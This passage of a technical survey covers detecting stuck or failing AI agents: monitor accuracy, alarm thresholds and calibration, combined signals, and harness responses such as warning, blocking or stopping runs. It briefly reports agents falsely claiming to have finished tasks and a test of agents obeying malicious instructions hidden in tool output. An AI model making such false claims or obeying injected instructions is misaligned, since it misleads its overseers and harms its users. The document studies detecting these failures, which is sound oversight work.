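A prediction need not be perfect to be worth acting on, so the useful question is how good it has to be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated this by replaying recorded runs. In their replay, a program has a fixed token budget and tries to solve as many different tasks as possible. It picks a task, draws one of the recorded runs at random, pays for the tokens and records whether the run succeeded. They compared several ways of spending the budget on 250 coding tasks:

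- **Taking turns.** The program works through the tasks in rotation.
- **Stopping.** It does the same but abandons a run if a monitor rates it as likely to fail after five turns.
- **Allocation.** It favours tasks with a high chance of success for their cost, starting from another model's success rates and updating them as runs finish.
- **Allocation with stopping.** It combines the two.

Stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and no more tasks than taking turns. Adding the monitor to allocation reduced the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which was within the range expected by chance. The replay counted an abandoned run's tokens only up to the point where it stopped, which favoured stopping.

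They then replaced the real monitor with artificial ones whose within-task AUROC they could set. Adding one to allocation began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's errors were concentrated on harder tasks, the AUROC had to be 0.90 to 1.00. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and helped only at 25 million.

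With a small budget, the program can probably use all its tokens on promising tasks, so it rarely starts the runs that a monitor would stop. The thresholds don't apply to someone who needs one particular bug fixed, because that person cannot use the saved tokens on an easier bug. They also apply only to a decision after five turns. An alarm on a run that has failed in the same way for 30 turns could save tokens at a much lower overall AUROC.

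### Restarting the same task

Srinivasan and colleagues replayed a different decision, in which the harness can either continue a run that has reached 20,000 tokens or discard it and restart the task from scratch. Both runs share one token cap, so with a cap of 75,000, the replacement has 55,000 tokens left. A replacement that would succeed after 50,000 tokens counts as a success, but one that needs 60,000 runs out of tokens, even though it would have fitted within the original cap.

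The table shows the share of tasks solved with that cap. The harness restarted either the half of active runs with the lowest predicted chance of success or a random half. The figures for random restarts were calculated from the published differences.

| Harness and model | Continue | Restart low-scoring half | Restart random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
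| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing was best in every row. The comparison covered 224 configurations across four caps, seven score thresholds and both ways of choosing runs. In 216 of them, continuing matched or beat restarting on both success rate and token use, and beat it on at least one. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 percentage points but used 376 more tokens on average.

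For SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, restarting the runs that the predictor scored low beat restarting random ones by 1.98 percentage points, but mostly because the predictor recognised easy tasks, not failing runs. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute about 1.75 points of the gain to which tasks the harness restarted, and only about 0.24 to which runs of a task it restarted. Random restarts discard many runs of easy tasks that were about to succeed, and the predictor avoided some of this damage. A study that compared the predictor only with random restarts would have overstated its ability to recognise failing runs.

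The replay is strong evidence against using a general failure score to discard runs early. It does not cover restarts that keep earlier edits or restarts triggered by a confirmed loop. Runs discarded in the replay still had a fair chance of success, but a run that has repeated the same failure many times may have almost none. The benefit of restarting such a run would depend on how many tokens are left.

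In Bulut's maths experiments, continuing also beat restarting in all nine comparisons with exactly matched token budgets. But Bulut chose cases whose partial reasoning already led to a correct answer most of the time. The results show that good partial work is worth keeping, but provide no evidence about stuck runs.

### Ranking unfinished runs of one task

More encouraging evidence comes from a method that compares several unfinished runs of the same task. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, call it Contextual Early Reward. It works in four stages:

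1. The agent starts several runs of a coding task, and the harness pauses them after a set number of steps.
2. The harness retrieves lessons from past runs of other tasks.
3. A language model reads the paused runs and the lessons, then writes a list of weighted criteria for this task at this stage.
4. A judge scores every run on the same criteria and must cite evidence from the run. The harness continues the most promising ones.

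A run's overall score is the weighted average of its criterion scores, Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, where *r*ₖ is the score on criterion *k* and *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight. Some criteria come close to detecting stuck runs. For one task, the judge checked whether the agent had learned something concrete from a blocked command rather than continuing with setup or cycling through incompatible changes.

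The table gives success rates on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows the success rate if the best of eight finished runs were always chosen.

| Model | Random choice | Early reward, 20 steps | Early reward, 60 steps | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 78.6% |

At 60 steps, the method closed about half the gap between a random and a perfect choice. Recognising hard tasks cannot explain this, because the candidates in each choice all come from the same task. However, the system branches from promising runs and explores several continuations, so the gain reflects better search as well as better prediction. Some runs had finished before the checkpoint, although Yao and colleagues report that the advantage held among unfinished runs.

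A separate training experiment measured prediction more directly. The judge compared runs of the same task after 40 steps, and its ranking agreed with the final test results in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, which is roughly comparable to a within-task AUROC of 0.61. The judge had the advantage of criteria that a stronger model had written for each task after studying earlier runs with known outcomes.

These results are better than the 0.50 that Srinivasan and colleagues found, perhaps because the judge considers the agent's actions in light of the task instead of counting commands. The agents' behaviour may also help. Yao and colleagues observed that the agents often corrected small errors, for instance by opening a more relevant file, but rarely gave up a wrong idea about the cause of a bug, so an early mistake like the invoice agent's can persist to the end of the run.

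The scores are hard to turn into an alarm, though, because they only have to rank runs of the same task correctly. A score of 0.6 may be good for one task and poor for another, and a harness with a single run has no other score to compare it with.

### Training confidence on outcomes

Hathidara trained an agent to predict its final outcome, and most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks it would fail. AUROC over the first three steps, calculated from each task's average confidence alone, rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90 across the four versions of the training. Among runs of the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. On the few tasks that had both successful and failed runs before and after training, this within-task score fell slightly for every version, but the drops could be due to chance.

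Training improved the recognition of hard tasks even at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback from the environment. Pooled AUROC at that step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This is partly because every step in the training data is labeled with the final outcome of its run. If all six runs of a task fail, the model learns to state low confidence throughout that task, but gets no example of how a successful run would differ.

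In a second environment, a text game called TextWorld, the model did about as well as guessing at telling runs of the same task apart over the first three steps. Within-task AUROC was 0.48 before training and 0.51 after, and a control version trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.52.

Recognising a task that the agent will probably fail is still useful, because a harness could send it to a stronger model or a person before the agent uses many tokens. After training, the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence came from runs that succeeded 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training and 20% for early steps overall.

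### Would the TerminalBench result survive?

Confidence looked most promising as an early signal on TerminalBench, where *Last Step Matters* found AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. Those figures have both weaknesses described above, because they pool 89 tasks and measure progress as a fraction of the finished run.

If each task had the same number of runs, at most 1 in 89 pairs of runs (1.1%) would come from the same task. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect) would then change the pooled AUROC by less than 0.006. The reported figures are therefore consistent with almost any within-task AUROC.

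For all three models, AUROC on TerminalBench changed little between 20% and 70% of the run. An agent can often judge a task's difficulty near the start, which would keep AUROC fairly constant, while evidence about the particular run should accumulate and raise it. Much of the early result may therefore reflect difficulty. But command-line agents get definite feedback from their actions, and within-task prediction reached 0.65 by the twentieth turn in the Llama-3 runs, so some of the result might reflect how the particular run is going.

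There is better evidence for using confidence late in a research run. *Last Step Matters* grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of eight runs succeeded. Among questions with three to five successes, the AUROC of confidence was 0.54 just before the agent's last change of direction and 0.82 five steps after it. These questions were about equally hard for the model, so difficulty can explain little of the 0.82. The paper does not report a similar breakdown for TerminalBench.

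Such a test needs tasks that the same model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these can be scarce. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a coding agent ran eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, and only 21 had between two and six successes. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, between 22% and 41% of task-model pairs had both successes and failures. At those rates, TerminalBench would have only about 20 to 36 usable tasks per model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' test of hidden states had 142 usable tasks, enough to reliably detect an AUROC of about 0.55 but not 0.53. A convincing test on command-line agents would therefore need more tasks of medium difficulty, several runs of each, and confidence readings at fixed steps.

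## Combining the signals and setting the alarm threshold

A harness needs a rule that uses the scores from many steps to decide whether to interrupt the run, and an AUROC doesn't provide one. The following procedure produces such a rule for either signal or for both combined.

1. **Collect runs with the detector off.** Let it log its scores but not stop anything, and run each task several times.
2. **Label the runs.** Mark the stretch of steps in which the agent is stuck. Every run without such a stretch counts as healthy, even if it fails.
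3. **Split by task.** Use some tasks to design the detector, others to set its threshold and the rest to test it. All runs of a task go into the same group, so that the detector can't benefit from having met the task before.
4. **Choose a false-alarm budget.** Decide what share of healthy runs the harness may interrupt, such as 5%.
5. **Set the threshold.** Choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps within the budget on the second group of tasks.
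6. **Test once on the remaining tasks.** Report false alarms per run, recall, precision, and how many steps remained when the alarm fired. Compare runs of the same task as well, to check that the detector does more than recognise hard tasks.

### Why per-step accuracy misleads

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the steps in healthy runs. It is right on 99% of those steps, which sounds excellent. But one alarm is enough to interrupt a run, and a long run offers many chances for a mistake. If *p* is the false-alarm rate per check and the *n* checks are independent, the share of healthy runs with at least one false alarm is

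1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a detector that checks 80 times would interrupt 55% of healthy runs (1 − 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.55). With 10 checks it would interrupt about 10%, and with 300 checks about 95%. Hard tasks tend to take more steps, so they would get more false alarms even if the detector were equally accurate at every step. To interrupt at most 5% of healthy runs over 80 checks, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 1,560.

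Real checks are rarely independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, without any assumption about dependence, the rate per run can lie anywhere between *p* and *np* (or 1, if *np* exceeds 1). For the detector above, that range is 1% to 80%, so the rate per step can't replace a direct count of interrupted runs.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. This works very well if the checks are independent, but much less well if one false alarm makes another more likely. The table assumes 80 checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. In the last column, a false alarm raises the chance of another at the next check to 50%, while the overall rate stays at 1%.

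| Alarm rule | Healthy runs interrupted, independent checks | Healthy runs interrupted, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged step | 55% | 34% |
| Two in a row | 0.8% | 18% |
| Three in a row | 0.008% | 9% |

The last column is closer to how agents behave, because an agent that makes the same edit in 40 files looks repetitive for 40 steps in a row. Waiting for a third alarm still helps, but it lets every stuck run continue for two more steps, and we can only tell how much it helps from counts on real runs.

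### Why most alarms can be wrong

As noted earlier, precision falls when stuck runs are rare, so even a detector with a modest false-alarm rate per run can be wrong more often than it is right. If π is the share of runs that are stuck, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of healthy runs that the detector interrupts, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 100 of 1,000 runs are stuck, a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 catches 80 of them and interrupts 90 of the 900 healthy runs. Its precision is 80 / 170 = 0.47, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

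Lowering the false-alarm rate is usually the most effective way to raise precision. With 10% of runs stuck and recall still at 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a precision of 0.64, and a rate of 2% gives 0.82. Raising recall from 0.8 to 1.0 while leaving the false-alarm rate at 10% would raise precision only to 0.53. In practice, a stricter threshold lowers recall as well as the false-alarm rate, so a designer has to measure both.

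The share of stuck runs should be estimated from the agent's normal work. On a test set with equal numbers of stuck and healthy runs, the same detector would have a precision of 0.89.

### Setting the threshold and counting the runs

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to set the threshold. They treat a whole output as flagged if the score crosses the threshold at any step, which builds the accumulation of false alarms into the calculation. Suppose there are *n* healthy calibration runs and a given threshold flags *k* of them. For a budget ε, the threshold is acceptable if

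(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 100 healthy runs and a budget of 5%, *k* can be at most 4. The designer records each healthy run's highest risk score and sets the threshold at the fifth highest of these scores. An alarm fires only above the threshold, so at most four of the healthy runs would have triggered one.

This keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over many possible calibration sets, but the rate could exceed the budget for a particular set. A stronger guarantee needs more data. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 59 independent healthy runs would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Gao uses this reasoning to calculate how many healthy cases a designer needs before any threshold can meet the stronger guarantee.

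| False-alarm budget | Healthy cases needed, guarantee on average | Healthy cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

These are minimums, and with so few cases the threshold has to be above every healthy score. The cases must also be independent. Ten runs of one task share its difficulty and its typical pattern of steps, so they provide much less evidence than runs of ten tasks. One of Gao's four experiments had only 23 independent cases, too few to certify even a 10% budget, so the procedure returned no threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.87.

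Calibration can limit false alarms but can't make a weak signal informative. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model's solutions to mathematics problems using either a separate model trained to check each step or the lowest token probability in the step. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half. A single threshold did about as well as more elaborate statistical tests that need a separate model of the scores at each step, and it raised alarms earlier.

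A single threshold works less well for scores that tend to rise as a run gets longer, such as the maximum similarity described earlier.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure for a small neural network that predicts failure from an agent's actions and results. For each of four benchmarks, they used 70% of the runs for training, 10% for calibration, 10% for choosing between versions and 10% for the final test. With thresholds intended to flag 10% of successful runs, average recall ranged from 56% to 93% across the four benchmarks.

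They also measured how early each alarm came, which recall alone does not show. An older method for predicting the outcome of business processes caught at least 81% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended, when stopping it would save little. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents, so their results may be better than a harness would get on new work.

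### Thresholds that fail on new tasks

A threshold's guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested what happens when they don't, using safety filters based on text similarity. The threshold produced no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration cases for either of two models. On 192 legitimate test cases with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. The strict threshold also removed most of the useful alarms. For the model with the lower false-alarm rate, it cut detections from 11 of 19 real cases to 1.

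Gao found a similar gap in a test of whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to flag 10% of cases in which the agent behaved safely flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of them. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. It usually scored unsafe cases higher than safe ones, but some safe cases scored so high that the 5% threshold had to be above every unsafe score. Gao regards this test as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 unsafe cases.

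Loop detectors face the same problem, although neither study concerns stuck agents. A detector whose similarity threshold was set on bug fixes may interrupt every batch edit, and a confidence threshold set for one model may be useless for another. The test tasks should therefore include kinds of work that the calibration tasks lacked. If the false-alarm rate is much higher for one kind, those tasks need their own threshold or should run without the detector.

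### Labels from judges

The procedure depends on the labels, and labelling hundreds of long runs by hand is slow. One shortcut is to have a language model read each failed run and mark the first mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* tested such model-written labels by restarting a coding agent from intermediate points of its failed runs.

For each point, the harness rebuilt the exact state of the files and let the agent continue many times with its remaining steps. The share of continuations that succeeded is the *prefix value*, an estimate of the agent's chance of success from that point. If a step caused the agent to fail, the prefix value should drop there. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Of the continuations started just before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after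 it.

The researchers measured 47 failed runs this way, with an average of 331 continuations per run, and compared the results with labels from the judges GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3.

- **The judges disagreed.** The two GPT-6 models usually marked the same step. Among the other pairs, even the most similar one agreed exactly on only 21 of 57 runs.
- **Most labels marked harmless steps.** For 66% of the labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step.
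- **Few found the decisive step.** Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.
- **Some judges found mistakes almost everywhere.** Both GPT-6 models marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. With a weaker agent, they did so in all 10.

Human labels were not clearly better at locating where the chance of success dropped. A software engineer marked a mistake in only 1 of 10 successful runs, but when the researchers tested 10 marked steps, the chance of success did not drop at 5 of them.

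In a replay, restarting runs at the point a judge labeled lowered the expected success rate on these tasks by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because it also restarted runs that would have succeeded. Restarting at a point chosen from the prefix values raised the rate from 44% to 57%.

Asking for a single decisive step is part of the problem, because the chance of success declined over many steps in 30 of the 47 runs. Even with the full set of continuations, only 28% of simulated repetitions of the measurement found the exact decisive step. The *point of no return*, after which the researchers could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%, is more stable.

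For a loop detector, it is better to label what the agent repeats than where it went wrong, because an annotator can check whether three attempts used the same approach and failed the same way without having to decide which earlier step caused the failure. Two people should label some of the same runs, and the set should include successful runs to reveal annotators who label loops too readily. Running the agent onward from the supposed loop several times could then settle a few disputed cases. If it often succeeds, an alarm there would probably do more harm than good, but a low success rate from that point isn't enough to show that the agent is stuck.

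### Both signals, either signal, or one after the other

Suppose a repetition rule catches 80% of stuck runs and interrupts 10% of healthy ones, while a confidence rule catches 60% and interrupts 20%. The table shows what happens when a harness combines the two rules and 10% of runs are stuck.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
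| Confidence alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Both required, independent signals | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Both required, shared false alarms | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Either accepted, independent signals | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Requiring both signals removes most false alarms if the two rules wrongly flag different runs. In the fourth row, the confidence rule also flags every healthy run that the repetition rule wrongly flags. The combination then keeps all of the repetition rule's false alarms but loses 40% of its correct alarms, so it is worse than the repetition rule alone.

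The repetition and confidence signals are likely to be wrong at the same time because hard tasks produce both repetition and doubt. The confidence prompt can add to this overlap if it includes an instruction to lower the score for repetitive steps, as the prompt in *Last Step Matters* does. Adding more confidence measures doesn't provide independent evidence either, and trained combinations of them predicted no better than stated confidence alone.

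Raising an alarm on either signal suits cases where a missed loop does serious harm and a false alarm does little. To keep the false alarm rate within 5%, the designer can set each signal's threshold to give a rate of 2.5%. The combined rate then can't exceed 5% on runs like the calibration runs, however the signals are related. If the rule requires both signals, each threshold can be looser than it would be for that signal alone. In either case, the designer should calibrate the combined rule.

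A rule that requires both repetition and a confidence trend must specify how close together the two have to occur and whether confidence has to rise or fall. Embeddings may reveal repetition at step 8 while confidence doesn't fall until step 10, so the harness needs to allow a window of a few steps. Requiring falling confidence would miss an agent that repeats itself while growing surer of a wrong idea, and requiring rising confidence would miss one that doubts its approach but can't think of another. The labelled runs are needed to determine which pattern is more common for a given agent.

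The third option is to let one signal trigger a check of the other. With the same thresholds and window, this gives the same alarms as requiring both signals, but with less computation. Suppose the agent's confidence is queried separately, and only after steps that a repetition rule flags. If the rule flags 5% of steps, an 80-step run needs 4 extra queries instead of 80. The IBM hybrid used similarity as the second check and gained most of its precision from this arrangement.

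The first check can be very simple. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Classifiers that only weigh the words in a run reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks they had not trained on. When they flagged the same number of runs as the best language-model judge, they found four to eight times as many false claims. Advani recommends using the classifiers to select runs for closer inspection. An agent's wording may be a weaker signal of being stuck, but the result is a reason to compare any judge with a simple classifier at the same number of alarms.

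### A successful search under each rule

A run in *Last Step Matters* shows how the combinations differ. The agent had to name a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, in seven steps. Word overlap in the table is the Jaccard overlap between each query and the previous one.

| Step | Action | Stated confidence | Word overlap |
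|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% | – |
| 2 | Rewords the same search | 65% | 0.50 |
| 3 | Searches for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% | 0.09 |
| 4 | Combines the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55% | 0.18 |
| 5 | Opens the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% | – |
| 6 | Searches for Nobel winners from his school | 90% | 0.20 |
| 7 | Opens a page to confirm the answer | 95% | – |

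A rule that fires after three falls in a row would raise an alarm at step 4, one step before the agent opened the right page. A rule that fires when word overlap exceeds 0.75, the threshold Seah and colleagues used for reasoning, would never fire.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Either signal | False alarm at step 4 |
| Both signals | No alarm |
| Falling confidence triggers an overlap check | Check at step 4, no alarm |
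| High overlap triggers a confidence check | No check, no alarm |

The agent's confidence fell because its searches were not working, and it responded by changing them. Overlap is therefore low from step 3 onwards. The repetition signal captures this change, which a rule based only on falling confidence would miss.

But *Last Step Matters* chose this run to illustrate a change of direction, so the run can't show how often the combination works. It also doesn't show that the overlap rule is a good detector, even though the rule flagged nothing here. Two of the useless invoice searches described earlier had an overlap of only 0.40, so a rule that required both signals would have missed them however far confidence fell. Lowering the overlap threshold to catch them would flag step 2 of the ambassador search, but a rule that required both signals would still raise no alarm there because confidence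 had fallen only once.

### Four signals in CUDA Beaver

Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Beaver*, report what happens to alarm rates when the thresholds change. Their benchmark gives a model a broken program for a graphics processor, along with the error, and allows up to five attempts to repair it. The harness ends a run as soon as one of four signals fires:

- **Duplicate code.** The new attempt is identical to the previous one.
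- **Code cycle.** The new attempt is identical to any earlier one.
- **Category oscillation.** The type of error, such as a compiler error or a wrong result, has changed at least three times in the last five attempts.
- **No progress.** Three attempts in a row end with the same type of error and the same main error message.

This combination raises the alarm when any one of the signals fires. The table shows how often the signals fired on the tasks each model failed to solve. The last three columns give the rate for all four signals combined, where the no-progress signal requires two, three or four identical failures.

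| Model | Duplicate code | No progress | Any signal, two failures | Any signal, three failures (default) | Any signal, four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 71.9% | 100% | 85.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 11.2% | 84.3% | 100% | 98.5% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 8.1% | 84.6% | 100% | 98.4% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 38.5% | 57.1% | 100% | 99.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.7% | 44.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 54.7% |
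| GLM-4.7 | 50.8% | 44.6% | 100% | 99.4% | 54.8% |

The models get stuck in different ways. GPT-5.4 never submitted the same code twice in a row. Like the agent in the invoice run, it changed the code but got the same error, so a check for exact repeats would have missed nearly all its stagnation. GLM-4.7 resubmitted its previous code in about half of its failed tasks.

Lowering the no-progress threshold from three identical failures to two raises GPT-5.4's rate from 85% to 100%, while raising it to four cuts the rate to 13.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the limit of five attempts, which leaves little room for four identical failures. A more basic reason is that they applied the new thresholds to stored runs, which the harness had already ended at the third identical failure, so the records could not contain a fourth. The last column matches the combined rate of the other three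 signals, which means the no-progress signal never fired at a threshold of four. The drop therefore doesn't show how often a fourth identical failure would have occurred, which is why calibration runs need the detector switched off.

The oscillation threshold was less sensitive. Requiring four changes in six attempts instead of three in five lowered the combined rate by at most 12.4 percentage points, while requiring only two in four raised it to 100% for every model.

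These rates cover only tasks that the model failed, so they are not false-alarm rates. When the harness stopped a run at the third identical failure, the model might have had two attempts left. If it would have solved the task with one of them, the alarm was false, but the results count the task as a failure and the alarm as a sign of stagnation. Li and colleagues describe their default thresholds as calibrated to the limit of five attempts. This gives the signals room to fire within the limit, but it doesn't prevent them from stopping runs that would have succeeded. Measuring false alarms would require letting the models use all five attempts and then counting how many solved tasks had set off a signal along the way.

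### A proposal to label confidence by type of action

A single confidence threshold applies to every step, even though a confidence of 60% may be normal for a web search and worrying for a calculation. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) suggests pairing each confidence value with its action type. A run would become a series of pairs (*c*ₜ, *k*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is the confidence at step *t* and *k*ₜ is a type such as information retrieval, calculation or code execution. A program would group an agent's tools into 6 to 10 types and search past runs for patterns that distinguish successful runs from failed ones, such as a drop in confidence when the agent moves from gathering information to writing its answer.

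The proposal would also adjust confidence when a tool's result contradicts the agent's expectations:

*c*ₜ = δ*c*ᵣₐᵥᵥ + (1 − δ) *c*ₜ₋₁ γ

Here *c*ᵣₐᵥᵥ is the model's confidence in its current reasoning, δ is a weight between 0 and 1, and γ equals the probability the model had assigned to the kind of result it received. Suppose δ is 0.5, previous confidence was 0.8 and current confidence is 0.9. If the last result was an error and the model had assigned it a probability of 0.1, the adjusted confidence is 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49. If the model had assigned the result a probability of 0.9, the adjusted confidence is 0.45 + 0.36 = 0.81. This adjustment could help expose an agent that stays confident while its tests keep failing. But the reduction would be smaller for an agent that now assigns a high probability to those failures, even though it is just as stuck.

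This is a plan, and Mao has not yet compared typed confidence with ordinary confidence on agent runs. The preliminary results on confidence come mainly from reasoning without tools. A separate pilot, which grouped agents' actions and did not use confidence, detected failed household tasks with an AUROC of 0.88. Counting how often each kind of action occurred did almost as well, at 0.86.

In an example with two agent runs, confidence in the failed run averaged 0.88 but dropped from 0.95 to 0.61 at one step before recovering, while the successful run had no large drop. An alarm threshold of 0.25 on the drop between steps would flag only the failed run. Because this threshold ignores action types, the example supports checking for sudden drops but doesn't test whether classifying actions by type helps.

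Grouping steps by type would not have prevented the false alarm on the ambassador search, because the first four steps were all searches and confidence fell at every step after the first. It might help with an agent that alternates between editing and testing, since the harness could compare each edit only with earlier edits. But it leaves fewer readings of each type, and a separate threshold for each type would need its own set of healthy calibration runs.

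## Responding to an alarm

When a detector fires, the harness can log the alarm, warn the agent, block the repeated call, change the model's sampling or context, undo recent steps, restart the task, hand it to a person, or stop. These responses are ordered roughly from least to most disruptive, with stopping last because it abandons the task, even though it uses no further computation. Earlier responses usually do less harm when the alarm is false, so they need less evidence.

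### A ladder of responses

OpenRouter's doom loop detection, which developers must enable, counts how often an agent repeats a call. As the count rises, the feature moves up a similar list of actions, each with its own threshold.

| Action | What the harness does | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records the repeat | 2 |
| Steer | Tells the model that it is repeating itself | Off |
| Escalate | Runs the next turn on a stronger model, has the agent consult an advisor, or both | Off |
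| Block | Refuses to run the call and returns an error that explains why | 3 |
| Stop | Ends the run but leaves it in a state that the user can resume | 6 |

If the count has passed several thresholds, the harness applies only the strongest action. With the default settings, it logs the second identical call, refuses the third, fourth and fifth, and ends the run at the sixth. The documentation warns that a model may retry a blocked call forever if the developer enables blocking but not stopping. Developers can exempt tools that are meant to be called repeatedly, such as one that polls for a status, and can limit how many times the harness calls in a stronger model.

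The documentation gives no test results for these thresholds. Testing them would require measuring how many failing runs each action turns into successes and how many successful runs it causes to fail.

### The break-even rule

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn those two quantities into a rule. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without any intervention, *r* the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

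Δ = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* + *pd* > *d*, which means that intervening helps when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

If an intervention spoils successful runs at the same rate as it rescues failing ones, it helps only when more than half of runs would otherwise fail.

Vasudev and colleagues tried the rule with Qwen-3-8B on 50 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. They ran the tasks with and without intervention and found that it rescued about 12% of failures (*r*) and spoiled about 56% of successes (*d*). The threshold failure rate is therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The agent failed about 89% of the time, so intervention should help under the rule. In 1,000 such runs, it would rescue about 107 of the 893 failures and spoil about 60 of the 107 successes, raising the success rate by 4.7 percentage points.

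The best method in the pilot gained 4.7 points, matching the formula, but this agreement doesn't test the rule because the formula only rearranges counts from the same runs. A better test is whether a pilot predicts results on more tasks. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. This was in the predicted direction, but it is only one benchmark, and the pilot had only about five successes per pass from which to estimate *d*.

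The value of *d* also includes ordinary variation between runs. Suppose an agent succeeds at random on 10% of runs, and the harness does nothing in either condition. In the second pass, 90% of the tasks it had solved would fail and 10% of the tasks it had failed would succeed. The threshold would be 90%, equal to the failure rate, so the rule would correctly predict no change. But a *d* of 90% would look like severe harm even though the harness had not intervened.

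The same calculation gives the precision an alarm needs to justify a response. If a harness intervenes only in flagged runs, *p* is the alarm's precision, the share of flagged runs that would fail without intervention, and *r* and *d* also apply only to flagged runs. A warning that rescues 10% of the failing runs and makes 2% of the successful ones fail is worthwhile if precision is above 17%. A restart that rescues 20% and makes 30% fail needs a precision above 60%. The alarm in the earlier example, with a precision of 47%, would justify the warning but not the restart.

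### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues also show that intervention can go badly even when the detector seems good. They trained a small critic model to predict whether a run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not trained on. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.6, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The harness could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

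No version of this response to an alarm raised any model's success rate on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5 percentage points with the least harmful version, falling from 64.0% to 38.5%. Qwen-3-8B lost between 2 and 7 points, and GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4.

The AUROC pools runs of 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect the critic's ability to recognise hard questions. But prediction quality can't explain why the models reacted so differently to interruptions. The critic's AUROC on MiniMax's runs was still high at 0.90, slightly lower than for the other two models, yet interrupting MiniMax caused 7.3 disruptions for every recovery.

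Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs that would have succeeded immediately. After a single undo, an agent would often drop a correct answer and start searching needlessly, which triggered more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening in the first two steps. A rule that requires three matching steps cannot trigger that early.

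They also compared the critic with simple rules for undoing a step, using Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA.

| When the harness undoes a step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| The critic's estimate is above 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| The critic's estimate is above 0.6 | 51.0% |
| At random, as often as the critic would | 49.0% |
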